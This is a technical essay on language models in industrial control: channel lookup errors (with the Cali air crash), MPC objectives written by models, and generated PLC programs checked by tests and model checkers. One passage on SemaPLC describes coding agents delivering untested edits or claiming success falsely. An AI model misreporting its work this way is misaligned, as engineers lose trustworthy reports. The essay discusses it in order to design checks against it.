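The main objection to the first view is that the model can still choose the wrong name from those that exist. In the cooling-water example, the return setpoint and the supply setpoint both exist, so the model could choose either one. None of the seven kinds of error in that example requires an invented name. Well-designed functions can prevent some of these errors. A function can accept temperatures only in Celsius, so that the model cannot get the unit wrong, or contain the whole start-up sequence of a turbomolecular pump, so that it cannot get the order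 wrong. But the model still has to choose the function and the device it applies to.

The worst known example is American Airlines Flight 965, which was descending towards Cali, Colombia, on the night of 20 December 1995. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996) explains that the controller offered the crew a different runway from the one in their flight computer, and they accepted. The new approach led past a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with the letter R. When one of the pilots entered R into the flight computer, it listed twelve beacons with that identifier in order of distance from the aircraft, and the pilot chose the nearest.

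That beacon was Romeo, near Bogotá, about 130 miles from Cali. The autopilot turned the aircraft east, towards the mountains, and it flew that way for about a minute while still descending. When the crew realised they were off course, they turned back towards the runway, but by then there was high ground in between. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 8,900 feet, and 159 of the 163 people on board died.

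The Colombian government had given both beacons the letter R and the same radio frequency. The company that prepared the navigation database could not store two beacons under one identifier, so it gave R to the beacon in the larger city and stored the other under its full name, ROZO. The company's charts still identified Rozo as R. Every beacon on the pilot's list was real, but the one he wanted was not on it. Aeronautica Civil considers his choice of the first entry a logical assumption.

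The crew's mistakes contributed to the accident along with the database. The airline required pilots to check the coordinates and get each other's approval before changing course in this way, and this crew, under time pressure they had largely created themselves, did neither. In later simulations, entering R produced a dashed line on the map pointing east-northeast, so the crew had a visible warning. The FAA's *Boeing 757-223* attributes the accident to the crew's errors in navigation and teamwork. The official contributing factors, listed in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995*, also include the difference between the names in the computer and those on the charts.

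The same thing could easily happen to a channel finder. Operators use the names on their screens and in their logbooks, while the agent searches a dictionary that someone else prepared. If the names differ, the agent may find an entry that matches the operator's word well but belongs to another device. A ranked list makes this more likely, because the top entry looks like a recommendation. The shortcut at DESY also returns a ranked list, and the agent has to notice when the right address is missing from it.

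### How errors add up

Most tasks need more than one channel. The ALS experiment with insertion devices, for example, needed channels for several devices and for the beam size. If each lookup is right 93% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that five lookups are all right is

0.93^5 ≈ 0.70.

About three in ten tasks would involve at least one wrong channel. With ten lookups, the probability of getting them all right falls to 48%.

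Errors are probably not independent. If the agent misunderstands a word such as "booster", it may get all five lookups in a task wrong. When errors are concentrated in the same tasks, fewer tasks fail than the formula predicts. The probability that all five lookups are right must lie between 65%, if no two errors ever fall in the same task, and 93%, if all five lookups always fail together.

To get all five of five independent lookups right 95% of the time, an agent would need to be right about 99% of the time on each. The existing tests are too small to show that level of accuracy. Even a perfect score on 104 queries would show only that the error rate is below about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% would take around 300 queries without a mistake.

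These figures count all mistakes equally, which is too pessimistic for some tasks. A wrong channel in a command may move a magnet, but one in a plot may be obvious as soon as someone looks at the graph.

### Replies to the objection

Supporters of the first view have three main replies. One is to check more than whether a channel exists. A channel's record can include its type, its units, its permitted range and whether it is writable. Software can then reject a temperature sent to a voltage channel, or a write to a readback. This removes many wrong candidates, but not the ones most like the right answer. Romeo was a radio beacon in the same country as Rozo, with the same identifier and frequency, so it would have passed most of these checks. A limit on distance might have caught it.

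Another reply is to tune the system for precision, so that it leaves out a channel when the match is uncertain, as the developers at Santa Barbara did. This is the right policy for commands, because an operator can repeat a request but may not be able to undo an action. It can backfire when the operator is asking a question. If an operator asks for the six ion-pump pressures in sector 11 and gets five, the missing reading may be from the pump with the problem. The agent should at least report that it left something out.

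The most promising reply is to shorten the list. A facility with hundreds of thousands of channels can choose the few hundred that operators need and show the model only those. Engineers can leave out interlock thresholds, obsolete duplicates and anything else the agent should not access. In the cooling-water example, a dictionary that contained only the supply setpoint would prevent the model from writing 18 to the return setpoint by mistake.

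But a short list can create the problem the crew had at Cali. If the operator meant the return water but the only cooling-water setpoint in the dictionary was for the supply, the agent would probably choose that one. The agent therefore needs a way to answer that nothing on the list fits. Chan and colleagues' agent can do this. In one simulated example, a user asks for a scan near copper's absorption edge on a beamline whose energy is fixed at a different value, and the agent explains that the beamline cannot do it. When several entries fit, the agent can ask the operator to choose.

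Someone also has to keep the list matched to the machine and to the way operators talk. Hellert and colleagues suggest recording failed searches and operators' corrections, and using them to propose better descriptions to the people who maintain the database. That would be slow at a facility with 40 years of old names, but it would help new operators as well as agents find the channels.

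## Second view: translate the goal into an objective and let a controller find the commands

Supporters of the second view want the language model to translate only the operator's goal. The model writes the goal as an objective, which is a formula for scoring possible plans, and adds limits that every plan must stay within. A controller then computes the commands using model predictive control (MPC) or a similar method.

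Norman's bather had to turn two taps at once to get hotter water at the same flow. A controller with a model of the taps can calculate both movements and correct them every few seconds. The language model only has to specify the temperature and the flow, so it doesn't need to predict correctly how the taps behave. Feedback also corrects for many errors in the controller's model, because the controller measures the result and recalculates. A language model that wrote a fixed list of commands would have to get the physics right in advance.

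### Language models as optimisers

*Large language models for human-machine collaborative particle accelerator tuning through natural language* (Kaiser, Lauscher and Eichler, 2025) tested the alternative, in which the language model chooses the settings itself. The tests used a simulation of part of ARES, an accelerator at DESY where five magnets determine the position and size of an electron beam on a screen. For up to 50 steps, the language model received the earlier settings and their results, then proposed new settings. The study covered 14 language models in 34 combinations of model and prompt, with nine runs each.

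The best combination, which used GPT-4 Turbo, halved the beam error on average. Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next trial, cut the error by 93%. An optimiser trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a score, cut it by 99%. For 16 of the 34 combinations, there was no version of the task in which all three runs produced a measurable improvement.

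GPT-4 Turbo did best with a prompt that asked it to minimise a function of five variables, without mentioning an accelerator. When the prompt described the magnets and the desired beam, the same model increased the error by 45% on average, though its results varied widely. Some weaker models showed the opposite pattern, so the effect of the wording was hard to predict.

These language models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones would very likely do better. But the established optimisers were also much faster. In their preprint of the same title, Kaiser, Eichler and Lauscher (2024) report that GPT-4 Turbo took 28 seconds per step when asked to explain its reasoning. On a laptop processor, Bayesian optimisation took about 0.7 seconds and the trained optimiser less than 0.0002. They also suggest the second view's approach, in which a language model proposes the objective and the actuators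 and an established optimiser does the tuning. This could save a lot of work, because setting up an optimiser for a new task currently takes experts in both accelerator physics and optimisation.

### What an objective contains

For one heater and one temperature, a simple MPC objective is:

minimise Σ [ q·|y(k) − r| + d·|u(k) − u(k−1)| ], summed over k = 1 to H,

subject to u_min ≤ u(k) ≤ u_max.

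Here y(k) is the temperature the controller predicts k steps ahead, r is the setpoint, u(k) is the heater power and H is the number of steps the controller looks ahead. The first term penalizes tracking error, adding q for every degree away from the setpoint at each step. The second penalizes movement, adding d for every percentage point by which the heater power changes. The solver rejects any plan that breaks the limits u_min and u_max, however well it scores on these terms.

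The ratio of q to d determines how much extra movement the controller will accept to reduce error. If q is 1 and d is 0.1, the controller will make an extra movement of 10 percentage points only if that reduces the error by at least one degree for one step. An operator who asks for a quicker or steadier response has not stated this ratio and probably doesn't know it, so the language model has to guess it from the request.

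### Two heaters and two sensors

In *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, Pershing, Stone and colleagues tried this at Brigham Young University on real hardware, a small teaching device with two heaters and two temperature sensors. Each heater also affects the other's temperature. The controller ran in 5-second steps. The researchers eventually want to let operators in drug factories adjust an MPC without learning control theory.

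Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, was chosen because it was capable enough and ran quickly on a local graphics card. Its prompt listed the controller's adjustable settings and the effect of each. Software also turned recent measurements into sentences, for example that a temperature was 19.1 °C below its setpoint. When the model proposed new settings, a program extracted them from its reply, and the operator typed y or n to approve or reject them. Only approved changes went to the controller.

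| Request | Change to the controller | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make temperature 1 faster and temperature 2 slower | Time constant cut from 30 to 5 seconds for temperature 1 and raised to 60 for temperature 2 | Temperature 1 overshot by about 3 °C; temperature 2 rose more smoothly |
| Prevent both temperatures from overshooting | Both time constants raised from 30 to 60 seconds | No overshoot, but a slower rise |
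| Smooth out heater 2 | Cost of movement raised from 0 to 10, then to 20 after another request | Fewer abrupt changes, but nearly 400 seconds to approach 40 °C |
| Keep temperature 1 and heater 1 within stated ranges | A band for the temperature and limits for the heater | The heater stayed within its range; the temperature briefly did not |

The time constant sets how quickly the temperature moves toward its setpoint. The controller follows a path that closes about 63% of the remaining gap in one time constant. In a single 5-second step, the path closes 63% of the gap if the constant is 5 seconds, 15% if it is 30 seconds and 8% if it is 60 seconds.

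All the changes moved the controller in the direction the operator asked for. The overshoot in the first test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the controller had already overshot by 2–3 °C with its default settings. In the second test, the language model also sent several commands that left settings unchanged, which was harmless but gave the operator more to read before approving the change. The study shows that the method can work, but not how often, because Pershing and colleagues show one run per request and report no error rates.

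### The band from 38 to 42 degrees

The fourth request was "keep temperature1 between 38 and 42 degrees, keep heater1 value between 20 and 70%". The operator used the same verb for both ranges, but the controller treated them differently. Leaving out the gradual path towards the band, its objective for the temperature was to minimise

Σ [ w_hi·e_hi(k) + w_lo·e_lo(k) ] + the cost of using and moving the heater,

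where e_hi(k) = max(0, y(k) − 42), e_lo(k) = max(0, 38 − y(k)), and 20 ≤ u(k) ≤ 70.

Inside the band, both e_hi and e_lo are zero. Outside it, each degree adds to the cost, but the solver can still choose a plan that leaves the band. Suppose one plan heats quickly and spends three steps at 43 degrees, while another never passes 42 but spends two extra steps at 36. If both weights are 1 and the heater costs are equal, the quick plan has a cost of 3 and the slow one has a cost of 4, so the solver picks the quick plan even though that plan exceeds 42 degrees. If w_hi is 2, the quick plan has a cost of 6 and the solver picks the slow one. The temperature can also leave the band because the controller's prediction was wrong, and the published test does not separate the two causes.

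The heater range appears only as a limit, with no penalty for crossing it. The controller sets the heater directly, so it can always stay within that range. The temperature results from the heater's output, so even a hard limit in the formula would apply only to the predicted temperature. A hard lower limit would have failed at once in this test, because the device started near room temperature and no heater setting could have brought it to 38 degrees by the next step. Engineers often make limits on outputs soft for this reason.

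The two ranges could also conflict. The device can cool only by reducing the heat, and the operator had forbidden the controller to set heater 1 below 20%. This hard limit may have kept the temperature above 42 for longer.

If the operator meant 42 degrees as an absolute maximum, the translation turned a hard limit into a soft one. The language model could not have done much better, because its list of settings contained no hard limit for temperatures. The operator would also have had little reason to type n, since the proposed change contained the number they had asked for. Pershing and colleagues acknowledge that strict temperature limits need other methods. Engineers could make a breach less likely by increasing w_hi or setting the top of the band at 40. But if 42 degrees would ruin a batch of medicine, the plant needs an independent interlock that shuts off the heater before that point.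 The agent should also tell the operator which limits are soft.

### What the objective leaves out

Anything missing from the objective and the constraints has no effect on the solver's choice. If the objective for the cooling water includes only the supply temperature, the solver may close the laser's valve on a hot afternoon, and a better solver will find that plan more reliably. A constraint that sets a minimum flow to the laser prevents this. Anything else the operator expects to stay the same also needs a constraint if the controller can change it.

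Supporters can reply that engineers write most of these constraints once, when they install the controller. The operator's request changes only a few settings, and the unstated conditions stay in place. This is a good reply if the language model cannot change the constraints. But the settings that Pershing and colleagues let it change included the heater limits. The solver would enforce a mistaken limit of 90% as strictly as the correct one of 70%. A safer design would let the language model tighten such limits but not loosen them.

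### Learning from repeated comments

Operators who can't say how to weigh a degree of temperature error against actuator movement can often tell that a controller is too slow or too close to a limit. *Chat-Driven Reconfiguration of Model Predictive Control* (Miyaoka, Inoue and Maestre, 2025) describes ChatMPC, which uses such comments to adjust the controller. Software classifies each comment and marks every adjustable parameter −1, 0 or +1, then lowers it by one step, leaves it unchanged or raises it by one step. If the next comment reverses the direction, the parameter has presumably gone too far, so the software makes the step smaller.

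In an invented example, a parameter sets how far the controller stays below a temperature limit. The margin starts at 2 degrees, and the operator would prefer 4.3. Each request changes it by one step, which starts at 1 degree and halves whenever the operator switches between asking for more and asking for less. Three requests for more margin bring it to 5 degrees. Two requests for less bring it to 4.5 and then 4, and another request for more brings it to 4.25. An operator who would accept a margin within a quarter of a degree of the ideal would have stopped after the fourth request, at 4.5.

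Miyaoka and colleagues prove that the parameters approach the user's ideal exponentially as comments accumulate. If the user accepts anything within a tolerance, the number of comments needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision. With a step that halves, a tolerance ten times tighter requires at most about seven more comments.

The proof assumes that the user has one fixed ideal and that their dissatisfaction is a convex function of the parameters, which rules out a second, separate optimum. It also treats the parameters as independent, so the best margin cannot depend on the speed. Most importantly, it assumes that the software reads every comment correctly. The proof therefore shows that the software reaches the right settings if it translates comments correctly, but provides no evidence that it does.

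The proof also requires each comment to give the right direction for every parameter that is not yet ideal, but the comments used to train the classifier don't do this. In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to pass a vase and a toy, and each training comment concerned only one of them. According to the published formula, the step shrinks only when two consecutive comments give opposite directions for the same parameter. If a user asks for more distance from the vase, then mentions the toy, then asks for less distance from the vase, the robot returns to its original distance with the step unchanged. Storing the last comment about each object would probably fix this.

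The robot adapted to two comments in each of two layouts. In a driving simulator, the driver's report let a car avoid an obstacle that its sensors had missed. Without the report, the car hit it. Miyaoka and colleagues leave contradictory, ambiguous and unsafe instructions for later research.

Timing is a bigger problem for industrial plants. The earlier *ChatMPC* (2023) gives the example of an electric wheelchair, whose user might comment every few seconds or minutes. The user must experience behaviour they dislike before they can correct it, which is acceptable if the wheelchair passes a little too close to a vase. A chemical process may take hours to show the effect of a change, and six rounds of correction could spoil several batches.

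### Turning words into forecasts

Operators also pass on news, for example that a conference deadline is approaching and the computers on a campus will soon use more electricity. *InstructMPC* (Wu, Ai and Li, 2025) uses a language model to turn such news into a forecast for the controller. The language model assigns a probability to each of several scenarios. Software then averages the disturbances recorded in similar situations, weighted by those probabilities, and the controller plans for the result without changing its objective.

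A mistake in a forecast is easier to correct than a mistake in a goal, because meters can measure how much electricity the campus used but not what the operator wanted. InstructMPC retrains the language model using the difference between its forecast and the meter readings a few hours later.

The mathematical guarantee is a bound on regret, which is the controller's total cost over T steps minus the cost it would have incurred with the best fixed forecaster settings, chosen in hindsight. The bound grows in proportion to √(T log T), which is slower than T, so the average excess cost per step approaches zero as the system keeps running.

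The bound applies to a process with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, which penalises large deviations disproportionately. It also requires the forecast to be an affine function of the forecaster's adjustable parameters, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, which is at best an approximation for a language model. The theorem assumes no limits on the controller's inputs or states, so it does not cover constraints such as the 20–70% heater range. InstructMPC lowered electricity costs in a simulation of a campus building with a battery, but the theorem doesn't apply to that simulation because it used nonlinear dynamics and a different cost formula.

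Averaging also causes problems where limits matter. If a large event has a 50% chance of happening, the average forecast is half an event, which will not happen. A controller that plans for the average may have too little stored energy if the full event occurs.

The guarantee also covers only the cost as the formula defines it. If the operator wanted to keep the battery full in case of a power cut but the formula contained only the electricity bill, the system could have zero regret and still let the battery run down.

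### Keeping a goal satisfied

Network engineers also want to control equipment by stating outcomes. *Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315) defines the main concepts and distinguishes fulfilment, which turns an intent into actions, from assurance, which checks that the network continues to satisfy the intent. Assurance is necessary because a system can meet an intent at first and gradually stop doing so, a problem called "intent drift".

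RFC 9315 describes two loops. In the inner loop, software compares the network's behaviour with the recorded intent and corrects any difference without human involvement. In the outer loop, the system reports back in terms the user understands, and the user can revise the intent. The document also recommends that the system be able to return automatically to an earlier safe state, because ambiguous instructions combined with automation can amplify errors.

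MPC already performs much of the inner loop, since it measures and recalculates at every step. But it checks the process against its own settings, which may not preserve the operator's request. In the Brigham Young test, "no overshoot" became a time constant of 60 seconds. If the heater aged or the room became warmer, the temperature might start to overshoot again while the time constant stayed at 60 seconds. An assurance function would store the request itself, count the overshoots and alert the operator.

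This would catch drift, but not an intent that the system had recorded wrongly. If the language model took "cooling water" to mean the return water, the inner loop would hold the return at 18 degrees all night and report that it had met the goal. Under RFC 9315, an intent is expected to remain in force unless someone states otherwise, so a plant request that applies only to tonight's run needs an explicit end.

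### Fixing the objective before operation

With reinforcement learning, engineers can translate the goal long before anyone operates the plant. They write it into the reward, the score that an agent learns to maximise. If the goal changes substantially, they usually have to train the agent again.

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) reports that several such agents now control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The process strips acidic gases from natural gas with a liquid called an amine, then uses heat from steam to make the amine reusable. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system. Engineer Live's trade report *AI agency* adds that the plant kept its safety and interlock functions.

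According to Yokogawa's initial results, the plant now uses 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and operators intervene much less often. These are the company's own figures, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when it published them. Neither account explains how the engineers set the reward, for example how they weighed steam savings against gas purity. The results show that trained agents can run a core process at a large plant, but not whether the reward captured everything the operators cared about.

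Engineers can test a fixed objective in a simulator for as long as they like. When a language model changes the objective during a shift, the only check may be an operator typing y. But a fixed objective cannot take account of an unusual request, so an operator who needs something different may have to take manual control. This matters less at a gas plant that does the same job all year than at an accelerator whose users keep asking for different beams. Engineers could also test several objectives in advance and let the language model choose among them. The model could still choose the wrong one, as with a list of channels, but every objective would have been tested in the simulator.

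## Third view: write the control program and verify it

Supporters of the third view want the language model to finish its work before the machine moves. The model turns the request into a control program, and engineers inspect it, test it and, where they can, prove that it meets its specification. They load the program into a PLC only after these checks, and the PLC runs it without the language model.

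Unlike a language model, which may produce two different commands when given the same request twice, a PLC program always produces the same outputs from the same inputs and stored values. Engineers can therefore check the program once, and the check stays valid until somebody edits it. A proof can also cover combinations of inputs that no tester would think of. Engineers can take as long as they need over the check, as they can with an objective fixed in advance.

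Writing and verifying a program suits standing instructions better than one-off requests. "Stop the pump if the tank is low" should hold every day for years, which justifies the effort, but a request to improve the vacuum for one evening does not. However, plants need many standing instructions, and programming them takes a lot of work. Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) write in *Spec2Control* that a mid-sized plant can occupy ten control engineers for more than a year.

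### The scan cycle and Structured Text

Each cycle of a PLC is called a scan. The program runs from top to bottom on a snapshot of the inputs, and the outputs change only after it finishes. A scan typically takes between 100 milliseconds and a second in a process plant and can be much shorter in a machine that handles parts. Some variables keep their values from one scan to the next, so an output can depend on what happened an hour earlier.

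Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, write the program's share of a scan as

(C′, Y) = Exec(C, X; Δt).

X stands for the inputs, C for the values kept from the previous scan and Δt for the time between scans. Running the program gives the outputs Y and the values C′ to keep for the next scan. Proving something about a PLC program means proving it about this equation applied repeatedly, once per scan.

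Engineers often write these programs in Structured Text, one of the languages in the international standard IEC 61131-3. It looks like Pascal and uses := to assign a value to a variable. The order of statements matters because each one uses the values that earlier statements assigned. If two statements set the same output, the later one overrides the earlier one.

### A pump and a tank

In an invented example, a pump draws water from a tank and would be damaged if it ran dry. A switch in the tank turns on when the level is low, and the operator has a start button. "Stop the pump if the tank is low" could become:

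```
IF level_low THEN
    pump := FALSE;
ELSIF start THEN
    pump := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

If the tank is not low and nobody is pressing start, neither line applies and the pump stays as it was.

To prove anything about this program, engineers need the requirement in a form that software can check. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with symbols for time, and the requirement becomes:

G (level_low → ¬pump)

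G means "at the end of every scan", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The formula means that at the end of every scan, if the low-level switch is on, the pump is off.

A model checker is a program that examines every state another program can reach. It either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that leads to a violation. The pump program here is small enough to check by hand. Its three variables can each be true or false, so there are eight possible combinations at the start of a scan. In the four with a low tank, the program turns the pump off, so the property always holds. Larger programs are much harder to check, since two stored 32-bit numbers alone have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations. Model checkers can avoid listing these one by one, but they still often run out of time.

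This program also satisfies the property:

```
pump := FALSE;
```

The pump never runs, so it never runs when the tank is low. The proof is sound and the operator has no water. The property left out something the operator took for granted, that the pump should otherwise work. We can add it, with ∧ for "and":

G ((start ∧ ¬level_low) → pump)

A model checker would now reject the dead pump after a single scan. But it would accept `pump := NOT level_low;`, which starts the pump by itself whenever the tank refills, perhaps while a technician is working on it. To forbid that, we need X, which means "in the next scan":

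G ((¬pump ∧ X pump) → X start)

If the pump is off in one scan and on in the next, someone must be pressing start. Yet `pump := start AND NOT level_low;` satisfies all three properties, and with that program the pump runs only while someone holds the button down. A fourth property would require a running pump to keep running until the tank is low:

G ((pump ∧ X ¬level_low) → X pump)

Together, the four properties determine what the pump does in every scan after the first. They are longer than the program and no easier to get right. They also rule out a stop button, because nobody mentioned one. Checking the properties against the request is a separate problem from checking the program against the properties.

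### From prose to programs

LLM4PLC, from 2024, was one of the first systems to combine language models with this kind of checking. It runs the language model's code through a grammar checker, a compiler (which translates code into a form the machine can run) and a model checker, then uses the errors to improve the code, with an engineer guiding the process. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (Anjum, Arshad and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised the pass rate from 47% to 72% on a real manufacturing testbed. More than a quarter of the code still failed, though language models were much weaker then than they are now.

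Koziolek and colleagues, who work at the automation company ABB, wanted to automate more of an engineer's job. They start from the control narrative, a prose document of 5 to more than 500 pages in which contractors describe how a plant should behave. One narrative, for example, allows acid into a reactor only while the level is above 20% and below 90%. Their system, Spec2Control, processes a narrative section by section. A language model identifies the control strategy, picks blocks from a library, connects them and sets their alarm limits. Ordinary software then draws the result as a function block diagram, a PLC program made of boxes and lines. Because the library is a closed list, the system also uses the approach of the first view.

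Koziolek and colleagues tested it on 10 narratives containing 65 test cases. GPT-5 identified the right control strategy every time, made 98.6% of the strategy's connections correctly, and set 168 of 173 alarm parameters correctly. These are good results, but the 98.6% excludes the "glue logic", the timers, arithmetic and true-or-false conditions that join the main blocks. They did not score this logic because it can be written in too many valid ways. An instruction like "stop the pump if the tank is low" could easily be implemented in this unscored logic. They report that the model turned interlock descriptions into correct conditions, though it sometimes omitted safety features that the small test library did not support well.

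The narratives may also have been easier than real ones, which can be inconsistent or incomplete. ABB's customers keep their narratives confidential, so the researchers had a language model write new ones from textbooks and plant diagrams, and engineers reviewed them before the test.

Koziolek and colleagues estimate that Spec2Control saves 94–96% of the labour, counting only the time to build and repair a diagram. An engineer still has to check what the diagram means, which they estimate takes a median of 43 minutes per section, with or without the tool. If we include that time and otherwise use their estimates, the saving falls to 63–72%, and most of the remaining labour is checking meaning.

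### A gate that remembers which version passed

Coding agents can also fail by editing a program after it passes its tests and delivering the new version untested. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate designed to prevent this. The team comes mainly from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA.

The agent first looks up the project's existing variables and blocks, then writes a program that uses them. The program then goes through three kinds of check: the agent reviews it against an engineer's checklist, a compiler builds it, and test software runs it with forced inputs and reads the outputs. A pass counts only if the log of tool calls confirms it, so the agent cannot just claim success. When a check fails, the agent can use the diagnostics to repair the program, at most twice per check. Any edit, however small, cancels every earlier pass. The gate accepts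 a program only when the current version meets all the criteria, and otherwise reports the task as incomplete.

In one test case, running the program exposed an error that compiling had missed. A refinery's narrative called for a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2500 when the flow transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. SemaPLC's draft compiled but used one value for both. When the test software forced a low flow, the output was 2500 instead of 500, and the agent corrected the program. A rival system, Agents4PLC, produced a program that also compiled, but it set the value for a failed transmitter and then overwrote it if the flow was also low.

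Tu and colleagues compared SemaPLC with LLM4PLC and two newer systems, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC, using seven language models. Agents4PLC divides planning, coding and verification among several agents, and AutoPLC looks up similar programs and uses compiler errors to repair its code. On 117 small tasks, an average of 72.6% of SemaPLC's programs passed a model checker that the agents could not access, compared with 63.9% for Agents4PLC, the next best. On 65 larger tasks adapted from the Spec2Control narratives, the researchers scored how closely each program's outputs matched those of a reference program. SemaPLC averaged 52.2 out of 100, and AutoPLC, the next best, averaged 31.4. In a test with one language model, adding the live run to the other two checks raised the score from 43.7 to 54.1 but barely changed how many programs compiled.

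A program counted toward the 72.6% if it satisfied at least 80% of its properties. The average task had about five, so a typical program could miss one and still pass. For a pump, the missed property could be the rule about the empty tank. The tasks came from an existing benchmark, and engineers revised 53 of the 117 after finding problems in the properties, such as wrong constants, contradictions and tautologies (properties that every program satisfies).

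In a separate analysis of 32 programs with a common type of timer, the model checker reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties. This may be a limitation of the particular tools, but much plant logic depends on timers, for example to give a valve time to close.

### Running programs against a simulated plant

SemaPLC's live test runs the program but does not simulate the machinery around it. Kim and colleagues add the plant in their October 2026 evaluation, with two more equations:

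P′ = F(P, Y, θ, Δt)

X′ = H(P′, θ′)

P is the state of the plant, including the position of each device and workpiece, and θ covers outside conditions. The program's outputs Y change the plant's state, and the new state determines the sensor readings X′ for the next scan. In one of their examples, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper is a little slow, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

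PLCWorld contains 100 tasks based on control patterns in industrial PLC projects. Half involve moving devices and half involve handling materials. Each task runs under several conditions, such as faster or slower devices, for a total of 473 combinations. Four practitioners reviewed the task descriptions. Reference programs completed every combination without breaking a safety rule, so all the tasks are possible.

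Six language models each wrote three programs per task, with no tools and no chance to revise. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases, where a program controls a single function, 84% of the medium ones, where several functions depend on each other, and 24.5% of the hard ones, where separate jobs share equipment. The hard tasks also have many more signals, so shared equipment may not be the only reason for the lower success rate. Across all six models, about 6% of the successful runs broke a safety rule.

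Kim and colleagues also adapted four systems (LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC) and ran each with GPT-5.5. The table gives the failures among programs that had already passed some check. A case is one program under one condition, and it counts as a failure if the program did not complete the task or broke a safety rule.

| Check the program had passed | Source of the program | Cases | Failures |
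|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and interface | GPT-5.5 alone | 1,393 | 37% |
| Syntax and interface | Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 1,170 | 31% |
| Compiler | LLM4PLC | 469 | 44% |
| Compiler | AutoPLC | 452 | 40% |
| Compilation and runtime checks | SemaPLC | 414 | At least 42% |
| Model checking of generated properties | Agents4PLC | 40 | 7.5% |

The last row covers only 11 of the 100 tasks, so it supports formal verification less strongly than it appears to. For another 69, the model checker reached its limit of two minutes per attempt. For 14 more, it found that the program violated a property, and the agents used up their repair attempts. Those 14 programs completed their tasks in 49 of 53 cases, almost exactly the same success rate as the verified ones. The groups are small and contain different tasks, but the checker's verdict seems to have been a poor predictor of whether a program would work.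 Some of the properties may have required things that the task did not.

All three failures in the last row came from one program. Its task was to release a workpiece onto a receiver, which had a sensor that turned on when the workpiece arrived. The program treated this signal as a sign that the receiver was ready, and waited for it before opening the gripper. The sensor could not turn on until the gripper opened, so the gripper never opened.

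The same mistake is possible with the pump. Suppose a program starts the pump only if a sensor already detects flowing water, and the property requires the pump to start only under that condition. The model checker tries every combination of inputs, including flowing water with the pump off, so it finds nothing wrong. In the plant, no water flows until the pump starts, so the pump never starts. In Agents4PLC, the language model wrote the properties from the task description without seeing the program, but it misread the sensor the same way when writing both.

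Overall, none of the four systems was clearly better than GPT-5.5 alone. SemaPLC succeeded in 55% of cases and AutoPLC in 63%, against 61% for the comparable run of GPT-5.5, and the differences were within the margin of error. SemaPLC led in its own evaluation, however. That evaluation used different tasks, and Kim and colleagues ran adapted versions of the systems with limited budgets, so the originals might do better.

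Doubling the final deadline fixed fewer than 2% of the failures to finish on time, so the failing programs were not merely slow. PLCWorld's main weakness is that nobody has compared its simulated plants with measurements from real equipment. The simulation also leaves out contact forces, so a real gripper could fail in ways that the simulated one cannot.

### Comparing every scan

Also in October 2026, Chen, Hu and colleagues tested programs without a plant in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, but looked at the outputs more closely. They ran each program alongside a reference program with the same inputs and compared all the outputs after every scan. The 301 tasks are fairly short, and the median reference program has 29 lines. Eight language models attempted each task once alone and once with each of the adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC, for a total of 9,632 attempts.

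About 84% of the attempts compiled, and 72% matched the reference in every scan, so 14% of the programs that compiled then failed. That failure rate is far below those in PLCWorld, probably because the tasks here are shorter and involve no machinery. The result is not evidence about formal verification, since the adapted systems left it out.

Some of the errors were brief. A shift register is a row of stored bits that move along one place at each step. A conveyor's controller might use one to remember which positions hold a part. GPT-4o wrote one that copied the new value into the first place, then copied the first place into the second, and so on. Because each statement used the latest values, the new value reached the end of the row in a single step. The register read 0000 when it should have read 0111. Two scans later a reset cleared both registers, and the outputs matched again.

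A tester who looked only at the final outputs would have missed this. In a sample of 157 programs with wrong outputs, checking only the last scan of each test missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34. Not all of these errors would matter in a plant. In another example, a light came on one scan late, which few people would notice. But a wrong bit in a register could send a part to the wrong place.

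Chen and colleagues also had language models write tests for their own programs. They generated five candidate programs, repaired those that did not compile and used the tests to choose between them, which raised the success rate from 75% to 83%. But in a smaller trial, the correct reference program passed only 75 of 138 usable sets of tests, so passing them is weak evidence that a program is right.

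### Requirements in restricted English

In these systems, a language model often writes both the program and the tests or properties used to check it. Few engineers want to write the properties themselves in temporal logic. They could instead use controlled natural language, which is English restricted to a small grammar in which every permitted sentence has one fixed formal meaning.

In NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), a requirement has up to six parts, in order: the scope in which it applies, a condition, the component responsible, the word "shall", the timing, and the response. An engineer could write the pump's first property as "Whenever level_low the controller shall immediately satisfy !pump", where the exclamation mark means "not". FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic by fixed rules, without a language model.

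PLCverif, a tool from CERN, translates a PLC program into a form that a model checker accepts. In 2023 researchers connected it to the requirements tool, and Tu and colleagues cite this integration in their account of earlier work. An engineer can now write a requirement in restricted English and have software check a PLC program against it. A language model could still write the program, or draft the requirement for an engineer to correct.

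The fixed meanings can surprise people who read the sentences as ordinary English. In FRET, "when" refers to the moment a condition becomes true, while "whenever" covers every step at which it holds. With "when level_low", the pump would have to be off in the scan when the level became low, but the program could start it again in the next scan, even if the level was still low. How well people notice such differences is an open question, though they would presumably find the sentence easier to read than the formula.

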